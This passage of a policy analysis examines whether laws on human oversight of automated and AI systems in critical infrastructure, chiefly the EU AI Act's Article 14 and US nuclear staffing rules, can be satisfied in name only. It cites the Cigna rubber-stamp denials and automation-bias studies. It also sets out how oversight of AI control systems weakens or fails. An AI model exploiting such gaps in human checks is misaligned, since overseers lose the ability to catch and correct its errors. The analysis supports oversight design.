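The draft's electricity examples suggest the opposite. In one of them, software predicts outages and warns the control centre, where an operator can switch loads to prevent them. The Commission says this is not a high-risk system because it is only one precaution among several and takes no action itself, but "only enriches the decision-making options" of the operators. The Commission adds that a false warning would not cause an outage. It does not discuss a missed warning, which seems the greater danger once operators rely on the software.

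In another example, an AI system forecasts grid imbalances under a human worker's supervision. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and lead to supply problems, but it still puts the system outside the category because there is no direct link between the system and the potential harm. The distinction between the examples is also hard to see. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it does so to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown, but not if it does so for a human operator to check.

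Human involvement cannot take a safety component out of the high-risk class, but it may help to show that the system was never a safety component. A utility whose operator rubber-stamps every proposal within seconds could therefore argue that its software only advises. If the regulator accepted that, Article 14 would not apply, and nobody enforcing it would check whether the operator reads the proposals. The draft gives this argument some support, but it might well fail for software that selects particular breakers, since that goes further than a warning.

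The guidelines do not appear to be final. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026), the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. In September the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page still referred readers to the draft and repeated the electricity examples. Even the final version will not bind anyone, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably start from it.

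The category may eventually grow. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission said in a report of 22 May 2026 that it would monitor proposals to include systems that are integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure. That wording could cover the forecasting and dispatch software that the draft leaves out. The Commission thought it too early to amend the list this year.

### Later deadlines and missing standards

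The high-risk rules were due to apply to infrastructure from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted on 8 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

McCann FitzGerald explains that a system already in use before 2 December 2027 stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities that use such a system have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private utility that installs its control software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could run it for years without meeting Article 14. Utilities tend to keep equipment for a long time, so this exemption may matter more for them than for most companies, though AI software that needs frequent redesign would lose it sooner.

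One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is legally presumed to comply, so for many companies the standard will matter more than the article. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month, while the others were still in development.

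Providers cannot yet use a harmonised standard to show that their oversight measures comply with Article 14. The May draft covers only which systems the high-risk requirements apply to, but the European Commission has said that further guidelines will help companies meet those requirements. Future standards and the further guidelines could still add what the Act lacks, such as a test of whether overseers notice faults.

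The Omnibus also relaxed the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development. The specific duty to assign competent people to oversight remains, but if a utility relies on its general staff training to meet that duty, the law now requires less of that training.

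### Distance, workload, time and orders

Articles 14 and 26 lack the limits that an infrastructure rule would need to exclude the three kinds of nominal compliance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that providers must comply wherever they are established, so moving the software company abroad does not exempt it. But the articles do not say where the overseer must be, only that the overseer must be a natural person with the necessary abilities and authority. A remote operator on another continent can therefore qualify, provided that the stop button works from there. A regulator might object to an unreliable connection, but would have no basis in these articles for objecting to a reliable one.

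The Act does not set a supervision ratio either. The best argument against having one person watch thirty sites is that Article 14 requires effective oversight throughout the period of use. One operator may be able to follow all thirty on a calm afternoon, but can properly attend to perhaps one or two when a storm sets off alarms at ten of them. A provider that sold its system for use at that ratio would have to explain how oversight remained effective, but neither the provider nor the regulator would have a published threshold for judging whether the explanation was good enough.

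The Act also sets no minimum time for a review. An operator who approves everything within seconds has the power to override the system and may be fully trained, perhaps even in automation bias. The system has "enabled" this person to oversee it. Article 26 governs whether the person actually does so, with the uncertainties already described.

A utility could not name the technician who opens switches on the software's instructions as the overseer under Article 26(2), because the technician has no authority to disregard or override the output. But it could name somebody else, possibly the remote operator with thirty sites, and the technician could go on following instructions. The Act's separate rules for AI that manages workers cover systems that allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. They probably would not cover software that sends whoever is on duty to a valve because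 the pressure is too high. Employers must tell their workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but the two articles do not give the technician a right to refuse the software's instructions.

### How strict could Article 14 be?

How much oversight the Act requires depends largely on the word "effectively" and on the rule that oversight must be commensurate with the risk. A regional grid is about as risky a setting as the Act covers, so on a generous reading its oversight should be among the most demanding. Wojdyło, who takes this reading furthest, starts from three models of oversight in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. A human can take an active part in each decision, monitor an automated process as it runs, or keep only high-level control over whether and how to use the system. He concludes that some high-risk systems need more oversight than others, and that the Act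 does not prescribe one model for all of them.

In his view, when a person must review the output depends on whether it can be undone. If it can, a person may be able to review a selection of results afterwards. If it cannot, the overseer can prevent harm only by deciding, before the system acts, not to use it, and that requires seeing each action in advance. He gives the example of software that watches several thousand students during an exam and expels those it classifies as cheating. An expelled student cannot get the exam back, so a person must see each case first and have enough time to examine it.

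On a grid, this would rule out approval within seconds for any switching operation that could do irreversible damage. It would probably also rule out a ratio of one to thirty. Wojdyło accepts that real oversight may make some systems slower, and he warns against using the word "appropriate" as an excuse to drop a safeguard. But he says that reviewing every action in advance may be very difficult for systems that manage critical infrastructure. Some protective actions must happen faster than a person can read a sentence, and requiring approval for those would make the grid more dangerous.

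A utility could use the same words to argue that advance review, if impractical, is neither appropriate nor proportionate, and that periodic supervision is enough. Wojdyło himself thinks high-level control might satisfy the requirement to be able to intervene or stop the system, if the aim is only to correct its faults for the future. In Andrews's article, Walter makes the more basic criticism that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about an AI once a human is looking over it, although people are not always good at judging an AI's decisions.

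The stricter reading fits the Act's purpose better, since oversight that never catches anything cannot reduce risk. A regulator or court would still have to turn "effectively" into a number of sites or seconds, and companies will choose their staffing levels before that happens. Article 14(5) is a more precise model. It specifies how many people must check, requires them to check separately, and forbids action until they have finished. An infrastructure rule could do the same for irreversible operations that are slow enough to review, such as reconnecting a damaged line or starting a planned shutdown. For faster operations, people would have to check earlier, when they decide what the software may do without approval.

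## How often does a reviewer's approval amount to a real check?

The AI Act sets no minimum time for an overseer to review a proposal before approving it, and companies rarely publish how long their overseers take. But journalists obtained an American health insurer's records of how fast its doctors signed off on decisions that software had prepared.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to process claims for certain routine tests and treatments. Software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code that the patient's doctor submitted. If the two match Cigna's list, Cigna pays. If they don't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's own doctors, called medical directors, for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

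In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figure came from internal company documents. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Former employees said the doctors did not open patient files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that it took about ten seconds to do fifty.

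The doctors signed in batches, so the 1.2 seconds is an average, and probably no single claim got even that much attention. The system was appealing because it saved so much time. Denying 300,000 claims takes about 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 20,000 hours at four minutes each, or nearly 60 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors.

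Former executives said that a properly reviewed denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to examine them. Fast sign-offs cut the cost of review to almost nothing, which made it worthwhile to deny those claims too. Similarly, a utility might find that grid software proposing hundreds of small adjustments a day saves money only if nobody has to read the proposals.

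Cigna called the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94 per cent of PxDx claims are paid automatically, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. It also said that the software is simple sorting technology that uses no algorithm or AI, and that its medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match. Its published reply doesn't include an alternative figure for how long they spend.

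The doctor is there to catch the cases that the matching gets wrong, even if Cigna is right that it is usually correct. In one such case, Cigna refused to cover Nick van Terheyden's blood test as "not medically necessary", though the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and found it justified. It also makes little difference whether PxDx counts as an "algorithm", since a lookup table can settle a claim as conclusively as a neural network can.

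Customers sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because the customers themselves alleged that doctors were using the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court said Cigna was in effect reading the plan to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and held that this conflicted with the plan's plain language even if Cigna's interpretation got the most deference the law allows. The plan had no phrase like "meaningful human involvement", but its promise that a named kind of professional would make the decision was enough.

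At that stage, the court had to assume that the customers' allegations were true, so it has not found that any reviewer spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. It dismissed the customers' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of them, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not sue over PxDx. Cigna had produced evidence that their claims never went through it, and they had none to the contrary. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the customers' claims broke the law. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they were still gathering evidence in August 2026, by which time Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

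### Reviewers who disagree for the wrong reasons

Company records show how long reviewers took, but seldom whether they would have caught a mistake. Experiments can test this because researchers know which of the AI's outputs are faulty.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an unusually large experiment, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game of trust for money, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. Some decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic"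 one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told those who saw the generic AI's recommendations that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals given the generic AI followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. They discriminated against women, whereas professionals who decided alone tended to favour them.

Yet they often overrode the AI. Even when its overall grade favoured one applicant by two points, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations reflected those preferences.

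This is a problem for any rule that judges reviewers by how often they refuse. An operator who refuses 45 per cent of the good proposals and 45 per cent of the bad ones isn't telling them apart, even though a control-room log showing 45 per cent of proposals refused would look like vigorous oversight. A regulator needs to know the difference between the refusal rates for good and bad proposals. The only practical way to measure it is to slip in some proposals that are known to be wrong, as the trial of overseers described earlier would do.

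Some of the professionals also took part in interviews and workshops, where they said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned how their decisions had turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concluded that human oversight alone could not prevent discrimination. It called for continuous monitoring of outcomes and guidelines on overriding the AI. Grid operators would at least get feedback, because an overloaded line is easier to notice than the wrongful rejection of a job applicant.

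### Automation bias among doctors

Medicine has clearer right answers than hiring, and experiments there do find that people accept a machine's wrong suggestions. The largest effect comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

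Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course were given six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent did. Physicians whose ChatGPT answers contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose answers were error-free. Because the comparison group had error-free advice, part of the gap may reflect the benefit of that advice rather than harm from the errors. Still, a utility shouldn't assume that a short AI course will enable its operators to catch its software's mistakes.

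The effort needed to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. On many approval screens, accepting a proposal takes one keystroke but refusing it means filling in a form. A rule could require the two to take equal effort, which would be cheap and easy to inspect.

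### Where review did help

Some results are better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and when the model's diagnosis was wrong, they repeated it only about 30 per cent of the time. Radiologists who instead saw five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood repeated a wrong first choice 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

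Seeing the AI's step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation also repeated the wrong ones only 25 to 31 per cent of the time. The step-by-step diagnoses were right slightly more often (80 per cent against 75), and when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

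In a second trial on physicians, researchers tried to direct their attention instead. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light probably helped because it showed physicians which answers to spend time on.

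The ratings, however, came from three other AI models. That may be fine for a hospital. But if a law requires a person in the control room because AI systems might fail together or act together, a person who looks closely only at what other AIs have marked red provides much less protection, because an error that all the AIs share would be marked green.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts) in 6.5 per cent of the responses from a medical AI called AMIE. Cardiologists overseeing the AI caught most of its hallucinations, and together they made fewer errors overall. They often described the hallucinations as mild. In one example, the AI reported a feature of the heart that the scan results did not explicitly state.

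AI can also speed up a human check of someone else's paperwork. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people reviewing requests for court rulings against debtors who had not responded to a claim. Reviewers with an AI aid were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each legal requirement, took over 25 per cent less time and made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance owed.

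Who the reviewers are seems to matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias used online crowd workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something close to their real job found much weaker bias or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people abandoned their own identification for a mistaken AI recommendation. The rate was 9.0 per cent among the US public and 3.9 per cent among West Point cadets. The study did not test the other kind of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the AI did not flag it.

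A certified grid operator is more like the cardiologists than the crowd workers, and has independent readings to compare with the AI's proposal. This is grounds for some optimism about one careful check, but weak evidence about the six-hundredth. The planted errors made up 30 per cent of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the ChatGPT cases. Grid software that was wrong that often would not stay in use for long, and an operator who has just seen two thousand sound proposals has less reason to look hard at the next.

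### 600 proposals in one shift

Suppose the AI system in the imaginary control room proposes 600 actions during one operator's 480-minute shift, which leaves 48 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, because the operator must look at the line's loading, consider an alternative and perhaps telephone a crew, the operator can check only 120 proposals, or 20 per cent, and approves the other 480 with just a keystroke.

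Four minutes is a plausible assumption. Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica story republished by PNHP, a physicians' organisation. Medical directors complained that they could not do a good job in that time.

If *n* operators each have *T* minutes, the system proposes *N* actions and each check takes *t* minutes, the share of actions they can check is *nT*/*Nt*, up to 100 per cent. A utility can raise this share by hiring people or by reducing the number of actions that need review. The table shows the effect of both. The second and third columns are for a rule that requires review only of high-risk actions.

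| Operators on shift | All 600 actions need review | 240 high-risk actions need review | 120 high-risk actions need review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under a rule that a human must approve every action, like the Senate version of California's SB 833, the utility would therefore need five operators where it now has one. If the law required the approvals but not the extra operators, a utility would probably keep one operator, who would approve actions without properly checking them.

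These figures are also generous, because they leave no time for breaks, handovers or the operator's other work. With six hours of actual review time, one person could check 90 actions, or 15 per cent. Proposals also arrive unevenly. If a storm brings 200 in one hour, a single operator can check only 15 of them, just when mistakes are likely to matter most. If each of the remote operator's thirty sites produced 600 proposals, the operator would have an average of 1.6 seconds for each, which is too short for a real check and not far from Cigna's 1.2.

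Better tools would help a little. If an aid cut checking time by a quarter, as one did in the default-judgment experiment, one operator could check 160 actions instead of 120, which is still only 27 per cent of the total.

Even a real check can miss a fault. If operators caught 70 per cent of the bad proposals they examined, roughly the rate at which Spitzer's radiologists declined to repeat a wrong diagnosis, an operator who examined a random 20 per cent of proposals would stop 14 per cent of the bad ones. The 70 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the share of bad proposals stopped rises in proportion to both the share examined and the rate at which examination catches faults, so a law should address both.

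Limiting review to high-risk actions is by far the cheapest improvement, as long as someone other than the AI decides which actions are high-risk. If the AI decides, it may mistake a dangerous action for a routine one, and no human will see it. Engineers could set the categories in advance by the type of equipment, the number of customers affected and whether the action can be undone. The Cigna system shows the danger of sorting by cost alone. None of its 300,000 denials looked worth a doctor's time, because each was small and could be reversed on appeal.

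Random checks on the remaining actions would offer some protection against bad sorting. Suppose that 100 of the 600 actions are high-risk. Checking them takes 400 minutes and leaves time to sample 20 of the other 500. If 25 of those 500 are faulty, the sample has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one. If only five are faulty, the chance is under 20 per cent. A month of such samples would reveal a persistent fault but would do little to catch a single disastrous action.

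### The engineer's seal

American states faced a version of this problem long before AI. A licensed engineer seals the plans for a bridge or building, and builders and officials rely on the seal because they cannot redo every calculation. The obvious abuse is plan stamping, in which someone without a licence draws the plans and pays an engineer to seal them. As with rubber-stamp approval, the paperwork looks the same as it would after a real check.

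Licensing laws deal with this by allowing engineers to seal only their own work or work done under their "responsible charge". The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which drafts rules for states to adopt, defines the term as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. California's statute defines it as "independent control and direction, by the use of initiative, skill, and independent judgment". Boards can suspend or revoke the licence of an engineer who seals plans without having had that control.

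California's licensing board also requires the engineer who signs to be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers about the decisions made on the project, in enough detail to leave little doubt that the signer knows the work. Someone who merely stamped the drawings would struggle to explain why a beam is a particular size.

The best-known disciplinary case followed the collapse of two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in July 1981, which killed 114 people. Jack Gillum had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, who worked for his firm, had managed the project. The steel fabricator's drawings changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, which doubled the load on a critical connection. Gillum's firm approved those drawings without calculating whether the connection could bear the load. The engineers argued that fabricators customarily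 designed such connections. Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

Gillum sealed a design from his own firm, not a stranger's, so this was not plan stamping in the narrow sense. That makes the case more relevant to AI. Gillum could point to a competent subordinate, a normal review process and an industry custom, much as a utility might point to a certified operator, an approval screen and a reliable supplier. He still lost his licence, because his seal covered the part that failed and nobody had checked it.

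Responsible charge already extends to work done with ordinary engineering software. Engineers have long sealed designs that rest on computer calculations, after choosing the method and the inputs and judging whether the results make sense. When an AI system produces the whole design, the engineer is closer to someone who receives finished plans from a stranger. A thorough review of the design might satisfy a lenient board, but it is hard to call that "direct control" of how the work was done.

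Supervising people also depends on knowing them. Over several years, an engineer learns which colleagues are careful and which rush, and checks their work accordingly. But an AI supplier can replace its model overnight, and what the engineer learned about the old one may no longer apply. Volume also makes review difficult. Engineers can spend weeks on a set of plans before sealing them, while the grid operator has 48 seconds.

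Responsible charge would fit a control room better if it applied to the limits within which the AI works. A named engineer could decide which breakers the software may open by itself, under what conditions, and what it must leave to people. The engineer would have time to study those decisions and could be required to sign them again whenever the supplier changed the model. For actions that still need individual approval, an inspector could borrow California's test by picking a few from the log and asking the operator why each was necessary, what the alternatives were and what would have made them refuse. An operator who had approved all 600 in turn could not answer these questions about most of them. The test doesn't require access to the AI's internals, and it is harder to meet in name only than a training requirement.

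### The moral crumple zone

The seal works partly because the person who uses it risks punishment. The same risk can do harm when an operator has no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can end up absorbing the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

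One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. A relief valve had stuck open, but the indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators, believing the reactor had too much water, cut back the emergency cooling. This was the wrong decision, but they based it on the information the designers had given them.

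Criminal law can divide blame in much the same way. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some blame, because she had been looking away from the road and could have braked. But her job was to watch a machine that almost always drove correctly and to react within seconds when it didn't, which people do badly.

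A company might find a rubber-stamping operator useful for this reason. It can use the operator's signature to satisfy the regulator, then blame the operator if something goes wrong. Tougher penalties for operators would make this worse, because an operator with 480 minutes to review 600 proposals doesn't have time to be careful, however frightened they are. Penalties could make operators refuse every proposal they don't have time to read, but only if the law protects them from being fired for the resulting delays.

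Missouri could fairly hold Gillum responsible because he ran the firm and could have refused to seal the drawings until somebody had done the calculation. An employee on a shift can't control how many proposals come in or how many colleagues are there to review them. The utility sets both numbers, so it should bear the penalty for them, and the approval log would provide the evidence, as Cigna's spreadsheets did.

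## Must an operator be at the controls, or can a plant run without one?

Federal regulation sets a minimum number of operators for each shift at existing American nuclear power plants and requires an operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. These are among the strictest operator rules for any infrastructure. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has adopted an alternative with no fixed minimum. It has also proposed another under which a reactor site might have no staff.

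### The control room under the existing rules

The Atomic Energy Act defines an operator only as an individual who manipulates the controls. The duty to have one present comes from a regulation, 10 CFR 50.54, whose paragraphs (i) to (m) set these conditions:

- Only a licensed operator may manipulate the controls, with an exception for supervised trainees.
- Staff may use other equipment that could affect the reactor's power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator who is present at the controls.
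- A licensed operator must be at the controls at all times while the reactor is operating.
- Senior operators, whose licence also lets them direct other operators, must be in charge of the licensed work.
- Each shift must have a minimum number of operators and senior operators.

A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site. If two running reactors share a control room, the minimum is two senior operators and three operators. In addition to the person at the controls, one senior operator must stay in the control room unless the reactor is in cold shutdown or refuelling.

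Keeping operators at the controls around the clock is expensive. Each position takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. Four positions therefore take about 17 employees, not counting cover for holidays and training.

An operator who is present may still not be paying attention. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that its operators had been sleeping on duty. They held valid licences and were in the control room. NRC guidance tells the operator at the controls to stay where they can watch the instruments and reach the controls, but someone still has to check that they are awake.

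The existing rules prevent one person from covering thirty sites. Thirty plants, each with one running reactor, need at least 120 licensed people on every shift. Operators also cannot simply move between plants. *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), limits an operator's licence to the facility for which the NRC issued it and the controls it specifies.

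### Staffing plans instead of fixed numbers

Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, is an optional set of rules for commercial reactors of any type. The NRC adopted it partly because the older Part 50, which includes 50.54, is based on light-water reactors, the water-cooled type that American power stations have long used.

The eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* requires a company to maintain the staffing described in a plan that the NRC has approved. The regulation sets no number, so the company proposes one and the NRC decides whether to accept it. The NRC had already begun to do this case by case, and in 2021 it accepted a plan from the reactor designer NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room.

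Part 53 also divides plants into two classes, which the eCFR's *§ 53.725 General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* calls "interaction-dependent-mitigation" and "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities. The first may need people to act if something goes wrong. The second must, according to the eCFR, meet the safety criteria "without reliance upon human action for credited event mitigation", which means the safety analysis may not count on anyone acting to limit the harm. The NRC decides each plant's class when it approves the operating licence.

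At self-reliant plants, generally licensed reactor operators replace operators individually licensed by the NRC. They do not apply to the NRC. The company trains and examines them, and the NRC learns who they are from a list the company sends once a year.

The qualification is still more than a formality. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, the NRC must approve the training and examinations in advance. Trainees must manipulate the controls of the plant or a suitable simulator. If an operator fails a requalification examination, the company must take them off duty until they pass a retake. But the company has an interest in the results, and it can waive an examination if its approved programme allows it.

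Part 53 keeps the rule that only licensed operators may manipulate the controls, but § 53.740 does not repeat the requirement that one of them be at the controls at all times. If a self-reliant plant has someone in the control room overnight, that is probably because its staffing plan requires it. The NRC also loosened the rule on other equipment that could affect the reactor's power. Section 50.54 requires an operator at the controls to know about and consent to its use, while § 53.740 requires only that an operator be monitoring plant conditions at the time, and does not specify where the operator must be.

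### When the grid asks for more power

In load following, a plant automatically changes its output to match electricity demand, in response to outside signals. The existing rules do not permit this, according to the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a proposed rule for small reactors. An existing plant can still raise its output when a grid controller telephones, but a licensed operator has to make the change.

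Part 53 permits load following if at least one of three safeguards can immediately reject a demand that might threaten safe operation: an automatic protection system with especially cautious limits, an automated control system, or a licensed operator. The automated control system can therefore be the only safeguard. The requirement that an operator monitor plant conditions while other equipment changes the reactor's power does not apply during load following.

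Suppose one of the power stations on the imaginary grid is a reactor licensed under Part 53, and the grid operator rubber-stamps the AI system's proposals to raise the reactor's output. The reactor's control system then accepts or refuses each approved instruction. The power station has complied with § 53.740(f), even though no person at the grid operator or the power station has examined the instruction.

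There is a good case for letting software refuse demands, because it can compare a demand with a temperature limit faster and more consistently than a person can, and reactors have long had automatic shutdown systems. But paragraph (f) does not require this software to be independent of the software that sends the demands. If both relied on the same faulty model, the reactor might accept the demands it should refuse. Cybersecurity rules or the plant's licence could require independence, but a law for the grid that copied only paragraph (f) would not require it.

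### Reactors with nobody on site

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed Part 57, which would go further. It would cover microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks, ranging from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. The NRC expects them to be useful to remote communities, military bases and disaster relief, among others, and the revenue from a reactor that supplies a village could not cover the wages of 17 operators.

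Part 57 has its own version of the two classes. An "operator-independent facility" is one where nobody has to act to keep the radiation dose from an accident below a set limit. Such a facility could use generally licensed operators, who would face fewer requirements than under Part 53. The NRC would approve the company's examinations but not its training programme. The operators would not need the medical examination that individually licensed operators must pass, because the NRC does not expect them to have a role in keeping the reactor safe.

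Several provisions would make it possible to leave the site empty:

- The control room could be outside the site boundary, and operators could command the reactor from there.
- Staff could monitor the plant over a wireless connection.
- A company could manage its operating programmes centrally for a whole fleet.
- The NRC does not expect to station a full-time inspector at these plants, as NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, its summary of the rule, also explains.

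A rule on fuel inventories is the clearest sign that the NRC expects sites with no one present. It would require companies that use more highly enriched fuel at "facilities without personnel on site" to take a physical inventory at least every six months, instead of the usual twelve.

Part 57 does not set how many reactors each remote operator may supervise. The company would have to support its staffing plan with an analysis of what the operators can handle, and the approved plan would become part of the operating licence. The company would need a licence amendment to change the number later. This gives the regulator more control over the ratio than the EU AI Act does. But the ratio depends on how sceptical the NRC is of each plan, and a company running a fleet has a strong financial reason to ask for more reactors per operator.

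Companies could also propose their own versions of some definitions if their safety analysis justified the change. They could not redefine terms that Congress has defined, which apparently include "operator". But Part 57 itself defines other terms, including "control room" and "remote operation", and a company could try to change those. An infrastructure law meant to rule out compliance in name only should probably not let the regulated company help write its definitions.

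Under the proposal, no licence would cover activities outside US jurisdiction. That seems to rule out a foreign control room, but it is less clear how the rule would apply to someone abroad who only watches the data or gives advice.

None of this is settled. The NRC called remote and autonomous operation a "paradigm shift" and asked the public whether to allow either at all, even at plants where an accident would do little harm. A presidential order gave the agency until 23 November 2026 to issue the final rule. On 22 October, the NRC finalised a different rule, on the use of data from government demonstration projects. Part 57 was apparently still pending then, because the NRC called that rule the first major change to reactor regulations since President Trump ordered faster reviews, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects*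 (2026). It is unclear whether the NRC met the November deadline, and the May proposal remains the best guide to its plans for remote operation.

The rules for existing plants could also change under a separate 553-page NRC proposal, which may be the agency's most consequential licensing reform in a generation (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

### If no individual manipulates the controls

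These relaxations expose a gap in the statutory definition. If an operator is an individual who manipulates the controls, a plant where software manipulates them has no operator. The company still complies with the rule about who may manipulate the controls, because that rule prohibits an unlicensed person, such as a cleaner, from moving a control rod but does not prohibit a program from doing so.

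The gap has existed since the introduction of automatic shutdown systems, which insert control rods without human action. It did little harm under 50.54 because a separate paragraph required a licensed operator to be at the controls. If a regulator removes that paragraph, a plant can comply with the remaining rule with nobody in the control room.

A court might partly close the gap by reading "manipulates" broadly. An engineer who tells the software to raise the reactor's power to 80 per cent is arguably manipulating the controls through it, just as a driver steers through a power-steering system. The NRC already treats directing the manipulation of controls as licensed work, and under Part 57 only an "auxiliary operator", who neither manipulates the controls nor directs their manipulation, could work without a licence. This reading works only if a person chooses the power level, because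 if an AI system chooses it, no individual meets the definition.

The NRC does not seem to want plants with no operator. In explaining Part 57, it assumes that a generally licensed or senior operator would have overall oversight of each plant. Every plant would also have to give its operators the means to assess an emergency and shut the reactor down immediately. But this requirement, like Article 14 of the AI Act, does not ensure that anyone is watching.

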